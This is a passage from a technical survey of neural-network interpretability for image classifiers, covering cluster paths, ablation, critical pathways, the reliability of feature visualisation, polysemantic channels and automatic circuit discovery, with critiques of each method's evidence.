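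The third path also shows how much the number of clusters matters. Its images share their first three labels with the red-patch cats, but each earlier layer had only two clusters, so these images had to join either the cats or the dogs. The shared labels therefore don't necessarily show that the network treats a green patch like a red one until the last layer. If the last layer also had two clusters, this path would not exist. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose three for that layer because they kept finding a third region when they tried different numbers.

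### Hair colour in CelebA

For a more realistic test, they trained a network to classify CelebA faces as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. It reached a test accuracy of about 87 per cent. Five clusters in each of four layers give 625 possible paths. The 10,000 sampled images followed 131 of these, and the 40 most common paths covered 93 per cent of the images.

| Labels given to the random forest | Faithfulness |
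| --- | --- |
| Last layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| Full path, 5 clusters in the last layer | 81% |
| Full path, 10 clusters in the last layer | 88% |
| Full path, 15 clusters in the last layer | about 90% |

The 90 per cent for the last layer is of limited use, because that layer consists of the five class scores and the network's answer is the highest of them. Dividing these scores into finer clusters makes the answer easier to predict but adds no information about how the network reached it. The 78 per cent for the earlier layers is more relevant to a path, although it doesn't show that the network uses the differences between the clusters.

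Kroeger and Bindschaedler choose the smallest number of clusters beyond which faithfulness stops improving much. This rule is clear, but it favours clusters that predict the answer, which may not be the natural groups in a layer.

They also altered the images slightly. The last column of the table below must count answers that stayed the same, not correct answers, because unaltered images score 100 per cent.

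| Alteration | Path agreement | Answers unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation of 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Shift of up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Both, with scaling of up to 10% | 77.4% | 90.4% |

They interpret the lower path agreement as an early warning that the network's internal processing has begun to drift. However, most of the drop comes from the shift, and the first of the four clustered layers is convolutional. As with İrsoy and Alpaydın's digits, moving a face changes which positions are active in that layer, even if the same channels respond to the same features. Averaging each channel over its map before clustering would show how much of the drift comes from movement alone.

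The images on individual paths suggested what some of the clusters represent. Two paths for grey hair differed only in the first clustered layer. One contained men and women in photographs with coloured tints, and the other contained men in formal suits. Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that clothing and hair shade very likely guided the decision on the second path. But older men in formal photographs often have grey hair and wear suits, so the images would look like this even if the network ignored clothing. The two paths also rejoin at the next layer, where the clusters no longer separate the suits from the rest.

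They make a better case for background colour. One path for blond hair contained mostly photographs of women against warm, earth-toned backgrounds, including several people with brown hair whom the network had misclassified as blond. They don't report changing the backgrounds of those photographs, which would test the explanation directly.

### A vision transformer and unfamiliar images

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied the method to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every stage. They clustered the images into 20 groups at each of three of the network's twelve blocks and into 100 groups by their final scores, which allows 800,000 possible paths. The 150,000 ImageNet images they used followed 28,712 of these paths.

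They see this 3.6 per cent as a sign that the network concentrates on a few routes. But 150,000 photographs could follow at most 18.75 per cent of the possible paths, even if each had its own. The 1,000 most common paths cover 47 per cent of the photographs, and the others average fewer than three photographs each. A person could not inspect that many paths, so the researchers used a language model to describe the visible difference between paths that diverge at only one layer. In the first block it described colours, such as "cool blue hues", and in a later one it distinguished clear skies from cloudy ones.

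Rare paths also helped detect images unlike the training data. Kroeger and Bindschaedler's detector reached an average AUC of 0.97 on each of three convolutional networks. The best of three older methods reached 0.94 for faces, 0.96 for house numbers and 0.79 for CIFAR-10. However, the detector builds its clusters from six summary statistics of each layer, such as the maximum and the variance, so its success doesn't validate the paths that people look at. The researchers also chose the number of clusters using random images from a collection that was one of the seven test sets.

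### What a shared cluster means

Image-cluster paths are best suited to showing the layer at which a network begins to represent images similarly. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes this for a very deep image classifier by looking for peaks where many images have similar activations. Two large peaks appear at layer 97. By layer 142, one consists mainly of animals and the other of artefacts. They split into peaks for individual classes only after that.

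This seems to conflict with Blocks, where Alsallakh and colleagues found that early layers separate broad groups almost as well as the output does. But they found the boundary between the groups by training a classifier on the labels. A layer can contain enough information to tell animals from artefacts long before the two form separate clusters, so the layer at which they appear to separate depends on whether a researcher measures information or clustering.

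It also depends on the number of clusters, which *HOLE* (2025) offers a way to check. It links images in one layer whose activations are closer than a threshold, raises the threshold step by step, and draws the merging groups as a Sankey diagram. In layer 2 of the six-image example, three pairs form at a distance of 1 and stay separate until 4, while the two-cluster grouping lasts only from 4 to 5. Three clusters are therefore the more stable choice. In layer 1, all six images merge at a distance of 1, so the split there was arbitrary.

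Even images in a stable cluster can move apart in the next layer, because that layer can amplify small differences between them. For example, the distance between dog 1 and cat 3 is 1 in layer 2 but 6 in layer 3.

The paths also don't show which channels or weights caused a split. A band between two clusters represents images, not a signal passing through connections, and the clustering never uses the weights between the layers. Subtracting one cluster's centre from another's would show which channels differ most between them, but some of those channels may have no effect on the next layer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler accept that their paths show correlation, not causation, and recommend them as a complement to circuit analysis, in which researchers intervene on individual parts of the network.

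## 2020 to 2024: testing whether the drawn path and its labels can be trusted

Drawings of channels and connections depend on three assumptions that their designers mostly left untested: that neurons which are active together matter together, that a small path which preserves the prediction is the one the network used, and that the picture in a channel's box shows what the channel responds to. From 2020 onwards, other researchers tested them and found problems with all three.

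### Removing neurons instead of watching them

CNNVis clustered neurons by their activations, assuming that neurons with similar activations have similar roles. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) compared neurons' activations with the effect of removing them. They used a small network design with three convolutional layers of 64 channels and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. They trained it on handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing, and it reached accuracies of 99.0, 95.3 and 91.2 per cent, respectively.

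For each network they recorded the activations of 17,280 neurons on 9,984 test images and used UMAP to place similar neurons close together. They then coloured this map in several ways. One colouring showed each neuron's activation on a single image. Another showed how selective the neuron is for one class:

$$AS=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{else}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{else}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's highest average activation for any single class, and $\mu_{\text{else}}$ is its average over the other classes. A neuron that averages 8 on trousers and 2 on everything else scores 0.6. Another colouring applied the same formula to changes in accuracy after ablation instead of activations.

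In the clothing network, the neurons active on a picture of trousers formed clusters on the map. The neurons most selective for trousers formed different clusters, and the effects of ablation formed a third pattern. Removing a few neurons even improved accuracy on one class. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure describes a neuron's role.

This is evidence against the assumption behind CNNVis, but they compared the colourings by eye and give no figure for the agreement between them. The ablation score is also unstable, because accuracy can rise for one class and fall for the rest. Changes of +10 and 0 percentage points give a score of 1, while changes of +1 and −0.9 give 19. In a convolutional layer they could remove only whole channels, so all the neurons in a channel get the same ablation score even if their activations differ.

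A more direct test would remove one cluster from the map and compare the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size. Meyes and colleagues instead removed a random half of a layer's units, because removing fewer made little difference, and repeated this 100 times. In the digit network, accuracy fell most for 7s and least for 3s. The network may devote more of its capacity to 7s or represent 3s more redundantly, and these averages don't distinguish between the two explanations.

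They also looked for links between how hard a class is, how many neurons are selective for it and how sensitive it is to ablation. They report nine correlations, each over just ten classes, and only one has a *p*-value below 0.05. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such value by chance 37 per cent of the time.

In one ablation, removing half the channels in the first layer of the Japanese-character network lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points on one class and by 0.4 on another. The classes stayed about as well separated in the later layers as before, and the damage became visible only at the output. A drawing of image-cluster paths, as in PathFinder and Cluster Paths, might therefore have looked normal through most of the damaged network.

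Meyes and colleagues point out that removing a single unit can't show whether the unit matters by itself or because it belongs to an important path. They leave the search for such paths to future work.

### A path that preserves the output by accident

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), ask whether a sparse path that preserves the output has to be the one that produced it. They start from the pruning objective, which the control gates of Wang and colleagues approximate. If Φ is the network's response to image *x*, **a** holds the activations and **m** is a list of zeros and ones that removes or keeps each neuron, the goal is

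$$\min_{\mathbf m}\;\mathcal L\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x;\mathbf m\odot\mathbf a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\mathbf m\rVert_0\le\kappa$$

so at most κ neurons remain and the response should change as little as possible. The objective compares only the responses. It doesn't check whether the remaining neurons were active on the original image.

A made-up network shows how this can go wrong. Two neurons have activations P = 4 and Q = 2, and they feed two more:

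$$R=\max(0,\;2Q),\qquad S=\max(0,\;P-3Q),\qquad \text{output}=R+S$$

On this image R is 4 and S is 0, so the output is 4 and all of it comes from Q through R. If the program removes Q and R, nothing inhibits S, so S rises to 4 and the output is again 4. The path from P to S preserves the output exactly and is as small as the path from Q to R, so they score equally on the objective. But in the original network S was 0, and removing P would have changed nothing.

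Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm that deliberately looks for paths containing neurons that were inactive on the original image. It repeatedly scores every neuron by activation times gradient and removes the one with the lowest score, but never one whose score is zero. Inactive neurons therefore remain, and some become active as the neurons inhibiting them are removed. They ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping 10 per cent of the neurons. About 69 per cent of the neurons kept had been inactive on the original photograph.

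That figure proves that bad solutions exist, but it is weak evidence about ordinary methods because the algorithm was designed to fail. The result for control gates is more informative. When the gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8 per cent of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths drifted much further from the originally active neurons. This is probably because random gates change the network before the search begins, so some originally inactive neurons are active from the first step.

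### Choosing neurons by their contribution

As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues select the neurons that contribute most to the response. Their simpler score, NeuronMCT, estimates how much the response would change if neuron *j* were set to zero:

$$c_j=\left|a_j\,\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

This is the estimate that the first AEVis used, except that it applies to single neurons and ignores the sign, so a path chosen this way can include neurons that lower the predicted class's score.

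The other score, NeuronIntGrad, is an approximation of the Shapley value. This is a neuron's average effect on the response when it joins every possible subset of the other neurons in its layer. Computing it exactly is infeasible, so the program scales the layer's activations from zero up to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way, in 50 steps:

$$c_j=a_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial\Phi(\alpha\mathbf a)}{\partial a_j}\,d\alpha$$

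NeuronIntGrad's scores in a layer add up to the difference between the response and its value with the whole layer at zero. Khakzar and colleagues use this to justify ranking neurons from all layers in one list and keeping those above a cut-off. The averaging also helps with redundancy, because NeuronIntGrad gives half the credit to each of the two channels that could preserve a prediction alone, whereas NeuronMCT gives both a score of zero.

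In the made-up network, Q and R get 4 on both scores, and P and S get 0. A silent neuron always scores zero because *a* is zero in both formulas. These paths therefore exclude silent neurons by definition, so their absence isn't evidence that the paths are right.

### What local linearity adds

Khakzar and colleagues then use the path to find the important pixels. They freeze every neuron outside the path at its original activation and take the gradient of the response with respect to the pixels, which they call the pathway gradient. A gradient is easiest to interpret if it stays the same when the image changes slightly, so they prove that the frozen network is linear in a small region around the image. If $z_j$ is the sum that neuron *j* computes before its ReLU, the region extends to a distance of

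$$\hat\epsilon=\min_j\frac{|z_j|}{\lVert\nabla_x z_j\rVert_2}$$

where *j* runs over the neurons on the path whose sum depends on the image. A neuron with a sum of 2 and a gradient of length 4 switches off at a distance of 0.5, and the nearest such switch sets the limit. Every selected neuron has a positive sum, so the distance is never zero.

The proof shows that the region exists, but not that it is large enough to be useful. It also does little to distinguish good paths from bad ones. Any neuron whose sum isn't exactly zero is some distance from its switching point, so a path that includes a silent neuron with a sum of −2 can be just as linear.

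Freezing also changes the network much less than pruning does. It leaves all the activations as they were, so the frozen network gives the original response for any path, even an empty one. Freezing therefore can't show that the path alone is sufficient for the prediction.

### The tests and what they compare

To compare paths visually, Khakzar and colleagues restricted VGG-16 to 2 per cent of its neurons and synthesised an image that maximised the response. For a photograph of figs, the contribution paths produced images of figs, while most pruning paths produced what looked like noise. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron on the contribution paths responded to a bird's eye, and the top neuron on the path from pruning with gates starting at 1 responded to feathers. The other pruning methods selected neurons with no visible connection to birds.

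They also tested the pathway gradient as a way to rank pixels. In one test, they removed the least important pixels first and measured how much the output changed. In another, they removed the most important pixels, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. The values below are areas under the resulting curves, and lower is better in every column. Grad-CAM is an older method that makes a heat map from the channels of the last convolutional layer, without selecting a path.

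| Method | Least important pixels removed, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |

Scoring neurons clearly works better than scoring pixels with the same kind of formula. The heat maps also changed, as they should, when Khakzar and colleagues randomised the network's weights, whereas some older methods produce nearly the same map for a random network. But Grad-CAM does about as well as the pathway gradient, so the results don't show that finding the important pixels requires a path.

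They also left pruning paths out of these tests, arguing that using them would be senseless. The results therefore support using contribution paths to find pixels, but don't show that contribution paths do this better than pruning paths.

### What a defender of sparse paths can answer

The best reply comes from the critique's own data, which show that with gates starting at 1, about 92 per cent of the selected neurons were active on the original image and the paths overlapped with those chosen by contribution. Khakzar and colleagues say this explains why Wang and colleagues found meaningful paths. A program could also exclude any neuron that was inactive at the start, which would remove the problem of S in the made-up network.

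That repair would be incomplete. Pruning can also raise a neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, which changes its role entirely, but such a neuron doesn't count as previously silent. The 8 per cent is therefore a lower limit on how many neurons play a new role in the pruned network. A fuller check would compare every selected neuron's activation before and after pruning.

A defender can also question the claim that silent neurons contribute nothing, because it depends on using zero as the baseline for a missing feature. Suppose a network uses a stripe detector to tell horses from zebras. On a photograph of a horse, the detector outputs zero, and the answer "horse" depends on that output. Setting the detector to zero changes nothing, so a path chosen by contribution would leave it out. But setting it to its average over all photographs might change the answer to "zebra".

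Pruning paths and contribution paths also serve different purposes. A pruning path shows which parts of the network are sufficient to preserve the prediction when the rest is removed, while a contribution path describes the original computation, with the whole network present. Khakzar and colleagues show that a path can be sufficient without describing the original computation, so anyone who draws a pruning path as the route an image took is claiming something the pruning objective didn't test.

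### Changing the picture but not the behaviour

The fig and bird pictures and the images in Summit's channel boxes are all based on the assumption that a synthesised image shows what a neuron responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test images. They made such changes in two ways.

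One is a small "fooling circuit" added to Inception V1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A separate classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. Three new units combine them, with *k* set to a large constant:

$$B=\max(0,\;D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\;F+kE-k),\qquad A=B+C$$

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During synthesis, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthesised preferred image shows a doughnut.

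Geirhos and colleagues did this for all the class units, moving every picture to a different class. They could also make units display the Mona Lisa. The classifier distinguished photographs from synthesised images with 99.49 per cent accuracy, and the network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.15 to 68.74 per cent.

The other method needs no classifier, because synthesised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units to ResNet-50 with a bias so negative that they output zero for photographs and become active only during synthesis. The synthesised images for all 512 channels of one layer then looked nearly identical, though the network's accuracy didn't change.

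Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter to an outside auditor, such as a regulator, who receives a network from a company with something to hide. A researcher who trained the network doesn't have this reason to distrust its pictures.

### Synthesised images in an ordinary network

To see whether unaltered networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that photographs and synthesised images produce in each layer of Inception V1. They chose ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each class's output unit. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation *s* between the activations of two images, and put the results on a common scale:

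$$\frac{s_{\text{synthesised}}-s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{different}}}$$

A score of 1 means that a synthesised cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

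The synthesised images being unusual inputs doesn't seem to explain the result alone. In all but the last few layers, photographs from NINCO, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's classes, resembled others of their own class much more than the synthesised images resembled photographs.

The experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. The correlation covers every position in every channel, up to 802,816 values in one layer, so it falls when the same features appear in different places. Photographs often have their subject near the middle, while a synthesised image may repeat a motif throughout. Averaging each channel over its map first would show how much of the difference comes from layout. Synthesis is also meant to leave out things that merely occur with the object,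 such as a sofa behind a cat, so even a successful visualisation should be less similar to photographs.

The check was also limited to output units, because their correct meaning is known. Most boxes in a path drawing contain hidden channels, and those might give better or worse results.

### Why a maximum says little about the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that there is no general guarantee that pictures of this kind show how a channel responds to other images. Synthesis searches for the image with the highest activation, and sometimes also the one with the lowest. Suppose two channels respond only to brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first stays inactive up to a brightness of 0.9 and then rises steeply, while the second reaches its full response at 0.1. An image of brightness 0 gives both channels their lowest activation and an image of brightness 1 gives both their highest,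 but at 0.5 the first is inactive and the second is fully active.

If nothing more is known, guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum has the smallest worst-case error. The proof covers neural networks in general, and the result holds even when the function is known to be convex or always increasing. Knowing that the function is a straight line in one variable would help, but no channel in an image classifier is that simple.

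The theorem concerns the worst case, so the pictures may still be useful in practice. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people guessed which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly. People did better than chance using synthesised images, and better still using top-activating photographs. Because the latter are real photographs, they would also pass the similarity check, but they are still vulnerable to tampering and they too show only the extremes of what a channel does.

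Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Carter and colleagues had earlier followed this approach when they checked their activation atlas by pasting baseballs into images.

A later response, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), tries to improve the pictures by guiding the synthesis with statistics from the features of real images and with measures of which parts of the network are relevant. The paper reports that people find the resulting images easier to understand. This might narrow the gap between synthesised images and photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues describe a risk of realism. If cows always stand on grass, a realistic picture for a grass detector may show a cow on grass, which would pass the similarity check while misleading the viewer.

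### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

Even a reliable picture can't summarise a polysemantic channel. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, such channels exist mainly because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Features can also share a neuron even when the network has enough neurons to represent each one separately.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, separate the meanings by looking one layer down. Suppose a channel responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes. Its activation may be 5 in both cases, but fur detectors supply it for the dog and line detectors for the maze. The method has three steps:

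1. Find the 100 images that activate the channel most.
2. For each image, score every channel *i* in the layer below by activation times gradient, $R_i=A_i\,\partial A_k/\partial A_i$, where $A_k$ is the activation of the channel under study.
3. Cluster these lists of scores with K-means. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron" with its own example images.

For a new image, the program computes the same scores and picks the nearest cluster centre. In a path drawing, that cluster would show whether a line into the channel on that image carries evidence of a dog or of a maze.

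Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. In ResNet-50, one channel responded to both printed letters and orcas. They used CLIP, a separate network that represents images as lists of numbers, to measure how similar each channel's example images were. For a few hundred of the 2,048 channels, splitting the images into two groups produced groups that were noticeably more uniform than the full set. By this measure, most channels in the layer have one main meaning.

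That probably underestimates how often a channel has more than one meaning, since the 100 strongest images are a tiny sample of what it responds to. A channel that fires most strongly for orcas and more weakly for letters might appear to respond only to orcas.

PURE produced more uniform groups than an earlier method, which clusters images by the activations of the whole layer and also picks up things the channel ignores. For a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon, for example, the earlier method was sensitive to whether the photograph also contained a boat or an aeroplane.

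Some of the failures are common in other uses of K-means. Dreyer and colleagues usually set the number of clusters to two, but at least two of their example channels seemed to have three meanings. A more basic problem is that CLIP compares images by appearance. One channel responded to toy windmills and dogs' ears, which CLIP separated. Dreyer and colleagues think the channel detects triangles, in which case it has one meaning and the split comes only from CLIP. A person may also make the opposite mistake, seeing triangles in both when the channel detects no common feature.

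### Building the split into the network

A virtual neuron is only a label for a group of images, so nobody can remove it or synthesise an image for it directly. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) raises this objection and splits the channel inside the network instead. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) point out that this method needs labelled concepts and leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret, and they propose a split that needs no labels.

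Like PURE, DUNE clusters the contributions from the layer below, but it uses a method that chooses the number of clusters itself. It then divides the channel's incoming weights among new subunits. If an input matters much more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. If several clusters clearly lead the rest, their subunits share it, and if none stand out, all the subunits get equal parts. For every input *j*, the parts add up to the original weight:

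$$\sum_{c=1}^{K}w_j^{(c)}=W_j$$

Suppose a channel has weights of 2 for fur, 1.5 for maze-like lines and 1 for brightness. It is split into a dog subunit with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and a maze subunit with weights of 0, 1.5 and 0.5. On a photograph with fur at 3, lines at 0 and brightness at 2, the subunits give 7 and 1, which add up to the channel's original sum of 8. The subunits have to be added before the ReLU is applied. For example, sums of 5 and −3 add up to 2, but applying a ReLU to each first gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5.

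Bağcı and colleagues emphasise that this leaves the network's output unchanged. That makes the subunits safe to insert, but it isn't evidence that they correspond to real concepts, since any division of the weights, even a random one, would preserve the output as long as the parts add up. That evidence has to come from other measures, such as how uniform each subunit's images are, on which they report results that match or come close to the best existing methods. They also adjust individual subunits to steer a model that answers questions about images, which PURE's virtual neurons don't directly allow.

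Both methods examine only one layer down, and the channels there may be polysemantic too. If the "fur" channel also responds to carpets, then carpets can also activate the dog subunit. Splitting every channel in every layer would address this, but it would add many more boxes to an already crowded drawing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a less demanding first step: scoring neurons by how polysemantic they appear, so that researchers can reserve detailed analysis for the worst cases.

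## 2020 to 2026: from hand-traced circuits to automatic and certified ones

A critical path shows which parts of a network a prediction depends on. Describing a circuit is more ambitious, because it also means explaining what those parts compute together. In 2020, Olah and colleagues traced circuits by hand in Inception V1, including the circuit behind a channel that detects cars.

The car detector takes its main input from three channels in the layer below, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The grids of weights show that windows excite the detector at the top and inhibit it at the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. From these weights, we can predict that an upside-down car will activate the detector less than an upright one. We could not predict this from a path chosen only because it preserves the network's prediction.

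The circuit is harder to follow in the next layer, where the information about cars spreads over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Tracing by hand is also slow. At one hour per channel, the roughly 5,000 channels of Inception V1 would take one person about two and a half years, and the next network would need the same work.

### The first automatic methods

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this inspection with a calculation. The user supplies a few images of a concept. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes how the program then scores the links between channels by activation times gradient, repeatedly refines the scores, and returns one circuit for whatever the images have in common. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) reports that targeted edits to such circuits changed predictions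 and made networks more robust. This is evidence that the channels affect predictions, but not that the concept's name describes what they do.

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) link directions instead of channels in their *Visual Concept Connectome*. A direction is a fixed mixture of channels, such as 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another. The method starts from images of one class, splits the class's concepts into finer ones layer by layer, and measures how strongly the concepts in different layers are related. Directions suit polysemantic channels because one channel can take part in several mixtures. But Kwon and colleagues point out that a direction doesn't correspond to any one component, so it is hard to say where in the network a concept is.

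### NeurFlow: core channels and their groups

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, return to channels, which they call neurons, but put them into groups. (They are a different team from the Cao and colleagues who worked on AEVis.) For one class, their program works as follows:

1. Take images that the network assigns to the class and cut them into patches at full, half and quarter size, about 2,500 in all.
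2. Start at the output unit for the class and find the 50 patches that activate it most.
3. Find the 16 channels in the layer below that matter most to the unit's response to these patches. These are its "core concept neurons".
4. Do the same for each of those channels, and so on down through the layers.
5. Split each channel's 50 patches into clusters, and score its incoming connections separately for each cluster.
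6. Put channels of the same layer into one group if they have similar clusters, and add up the connections between groups.

In step 3, the ideal choice for a target channel *a* is the set whose removal changes its top patches most. If $V_a$ holds the top patches of the intact network and $V_a^S$ those after the removal of set *S*, the goal is

$$\min_{|S|\le\tau}\big|V_a^{S}\cap V_a\big|$$

with τ normally set to 16. A layer of 1,024 channels has about 6 × 10³⁴ sets of that size, so the program ranks the channels by integrated gradients instead. This is the calculation behind Khakzar and colleagues' NeuronIntGrad, but applied to channel *a* instead of the class score.

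Step 5 gives a polysemantic channel several lines to the same input. If a channel responds to cat faces and car fronts, an eye detector below it can have a thick line to the cat cluster and a thin one to the car cluster. The weight of the line from channel *s* to cluster *j* of channel *a* is

$$w_j(a,s)=\frac{T_j(a,s)}{\sum_{s'}|T_j(a,s')|}$$

where $T_j$ is the integrated-gradient score over the patches in that cluster. This resembles PURE, which also separates the meanings of a channel by looking one layer down.

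#### What removing the core channels does

Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet with ImageNet photographs. For 50 classes, they removed the core channels or kept only those, then did the same with equally many random channels. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the core channels cut accuracy to almost zero, while removing random ones had little effect. Keeping only the core channels preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. The core channels are therefore necessary in some layers and close to sufficient in many.

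They also checked whether 16 channels were enough by adding 50 per cent more, ranked by NeuronMCT. The extra channels made almost no difference in ResNet-50. In GoogLeNet, they raised accuracy by 25 per cent when the restriction reached down to one particular layer, so the smaller set had left out important channels there.

Random channels are a weak baseline, since most of them have little to do with the class. A more informative comparison is with the method used for the hand-traced circuits, which picks a channel's inputs by the size of their weights. For 100 target channels, Cao and colleagues removed the 16 inputs chosen by each method and measured what share of the target's top patches stayed the same. The share was lower with NeurFlow's choice, by 0.082 in ResNet-50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet. With 50 patches, that is a difference of about four patches in ResNet-50 and less than one in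 GoogLeNet. For neighbouring layers in GoogLeNet, which has the design that Olah and colleagues studied, choosing inputs by weight would have been almost as good. Unlike weights, however, integrated gradients also work across several layers at once.

#### Whether the groups matter

NeurFlow brings back the grouping of channels that CNNVis used for simplification in 2016. But it compares clusters of patches instead of class averages, so a polysemantic channel can belong to several groups.

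NeurFlow calculates the weight of the line between two groups by adding the weights of the lines between their channels. These can be positive or negative, so strong connections can cancel out, an old problem that CNNVis avoids by keeping the two signs separate. When Cao and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the effect of removing several channels, they added absolute values, so the test doesn't show whether the signed sums are equally informative.

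The best evidence for the groups is a case study of bees. Earlier work by others had used captions of misclassified photographs to suggest that ResNet-50 associates flower petals with bees. In a late layer, NeurFlow found one group for pink petals, one for green backgrounds and one for bees. Most photographs misclassified as bees strongly activated the petal and background groups. Removing those groups changed the prediction, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. The images whose "bee" score fell most when a group was removed showed the feature that the group was supposed to represent.

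This goes further than Summit, where hand detectors appeared in the graph for tench but nobody removed them. However, it tests whether the channels in a group matter, not whether the grouping is right. The larger tests remove or keep all the core channels together, so they would give the same results for any grouping. One could test the grouping by dividing the same core channels into random groups of the same sizes. If removing a random group affected petal photographs as selectively as removing the petal group, the clustering would have added nothing.

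### Several circuits for one photograph

NeurFlow works backwards from a class, so it finds only what contributes to that class. Kwon and colleagues instead work forwards from a photograph. Their roots are the channels whose activation on the photograph is in the top 1 per cent for the whole dataset, and each root can grow into its own circuit. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, which allowed the sky, the flags and the clock to be drawn separately.

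From each channel, the program sets the activation to zero and records how much every channel *t* in the next layer falls. It then divides each fall by the total:

$$S_{NS}(t)=\frac{\max(0,\;a_t-a_t^{\text{without }s})}{\sum_{t'}\max(0,\;a_{t'}-a_{t'}^{\text{without }s})}$$

If three channels fall by 6, 3 and 1 and another rises by 2, their scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A line shows the result of an intervention on this photograph, which is better evidence than a weight or a gradient. But the channel that rose gets no line, so the drawing, like effective paths, omits inhibition.

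A high score isn't enough. Kwon and colleagues found that it can connect channels with apparently unrelated meanings, so they added a second condition. It compares the images that activate the source and the target most:

$$S_{SF}=\frac{|\mathcal S_{\text{source}}\cap\mathcal S_{\text{target}}|}{|\mathcal S_{\text{source}}|}$$

The program keeps a connection only if this overlap is at least the layer's average and the fall is unusually large. It then continues from the new channels until it finds no more connections.

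This second condition makes circuits easier to read, but it can also delete the most interesting connections. The wheel channel that feeds Olah and colleagues' car detector might respond most to bicycles and carts. If none of those images are among the ones that activate the car detector most, the overlap is zero and the connection disappears, even though the network uses wheels to recognise cars. The condition favours connections between channels that respond to the same thing over connections that combine parts into a whole. The circuits may look coherent partly because the program has removed connections between channels that respond to different things.

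#### Results on the network and on readers

Kwon and colleagues removed the channels in the circuits for 100 ImageNet photographs and measured the average logit. They also removed equal numbers of channels at random and from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing removed | Circuits removed | Random channels removed | Outside channels removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
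| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly matter, although much less in MobileNetV3 than in the ResNets. The comparison with random channels somewhat favours the circuits, because they start from channels that are exceptionally active on the photograph, while a random set will include many that are barely active. A comparison with equally active channels from outside the circuits would have been a harder test.

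Kwon and colleagues also take the small effect of removing channels outside the circuits as a sign that the circuits are complete. But they removed only as many channels outside the circuits as inside, so most of the network remained. To test whether the circuits are sufficient, they would have had to remove every channel outside them.

Another test ranked the connections in the last block of ResNet-50 and removed or added them in that order. Rajaram and colleagues' older method did slightly better, so splitting the circuit by concept did not help find the connections that affect the class. Kwon and colleagues answer that the older method gives only one circuit for all the concepts. None of these tests checks whether the circuits separate the concepts, for example by removing the "flag" circuit and measuring whether the network's response to flags weakens while its response to clocks stays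 the same.

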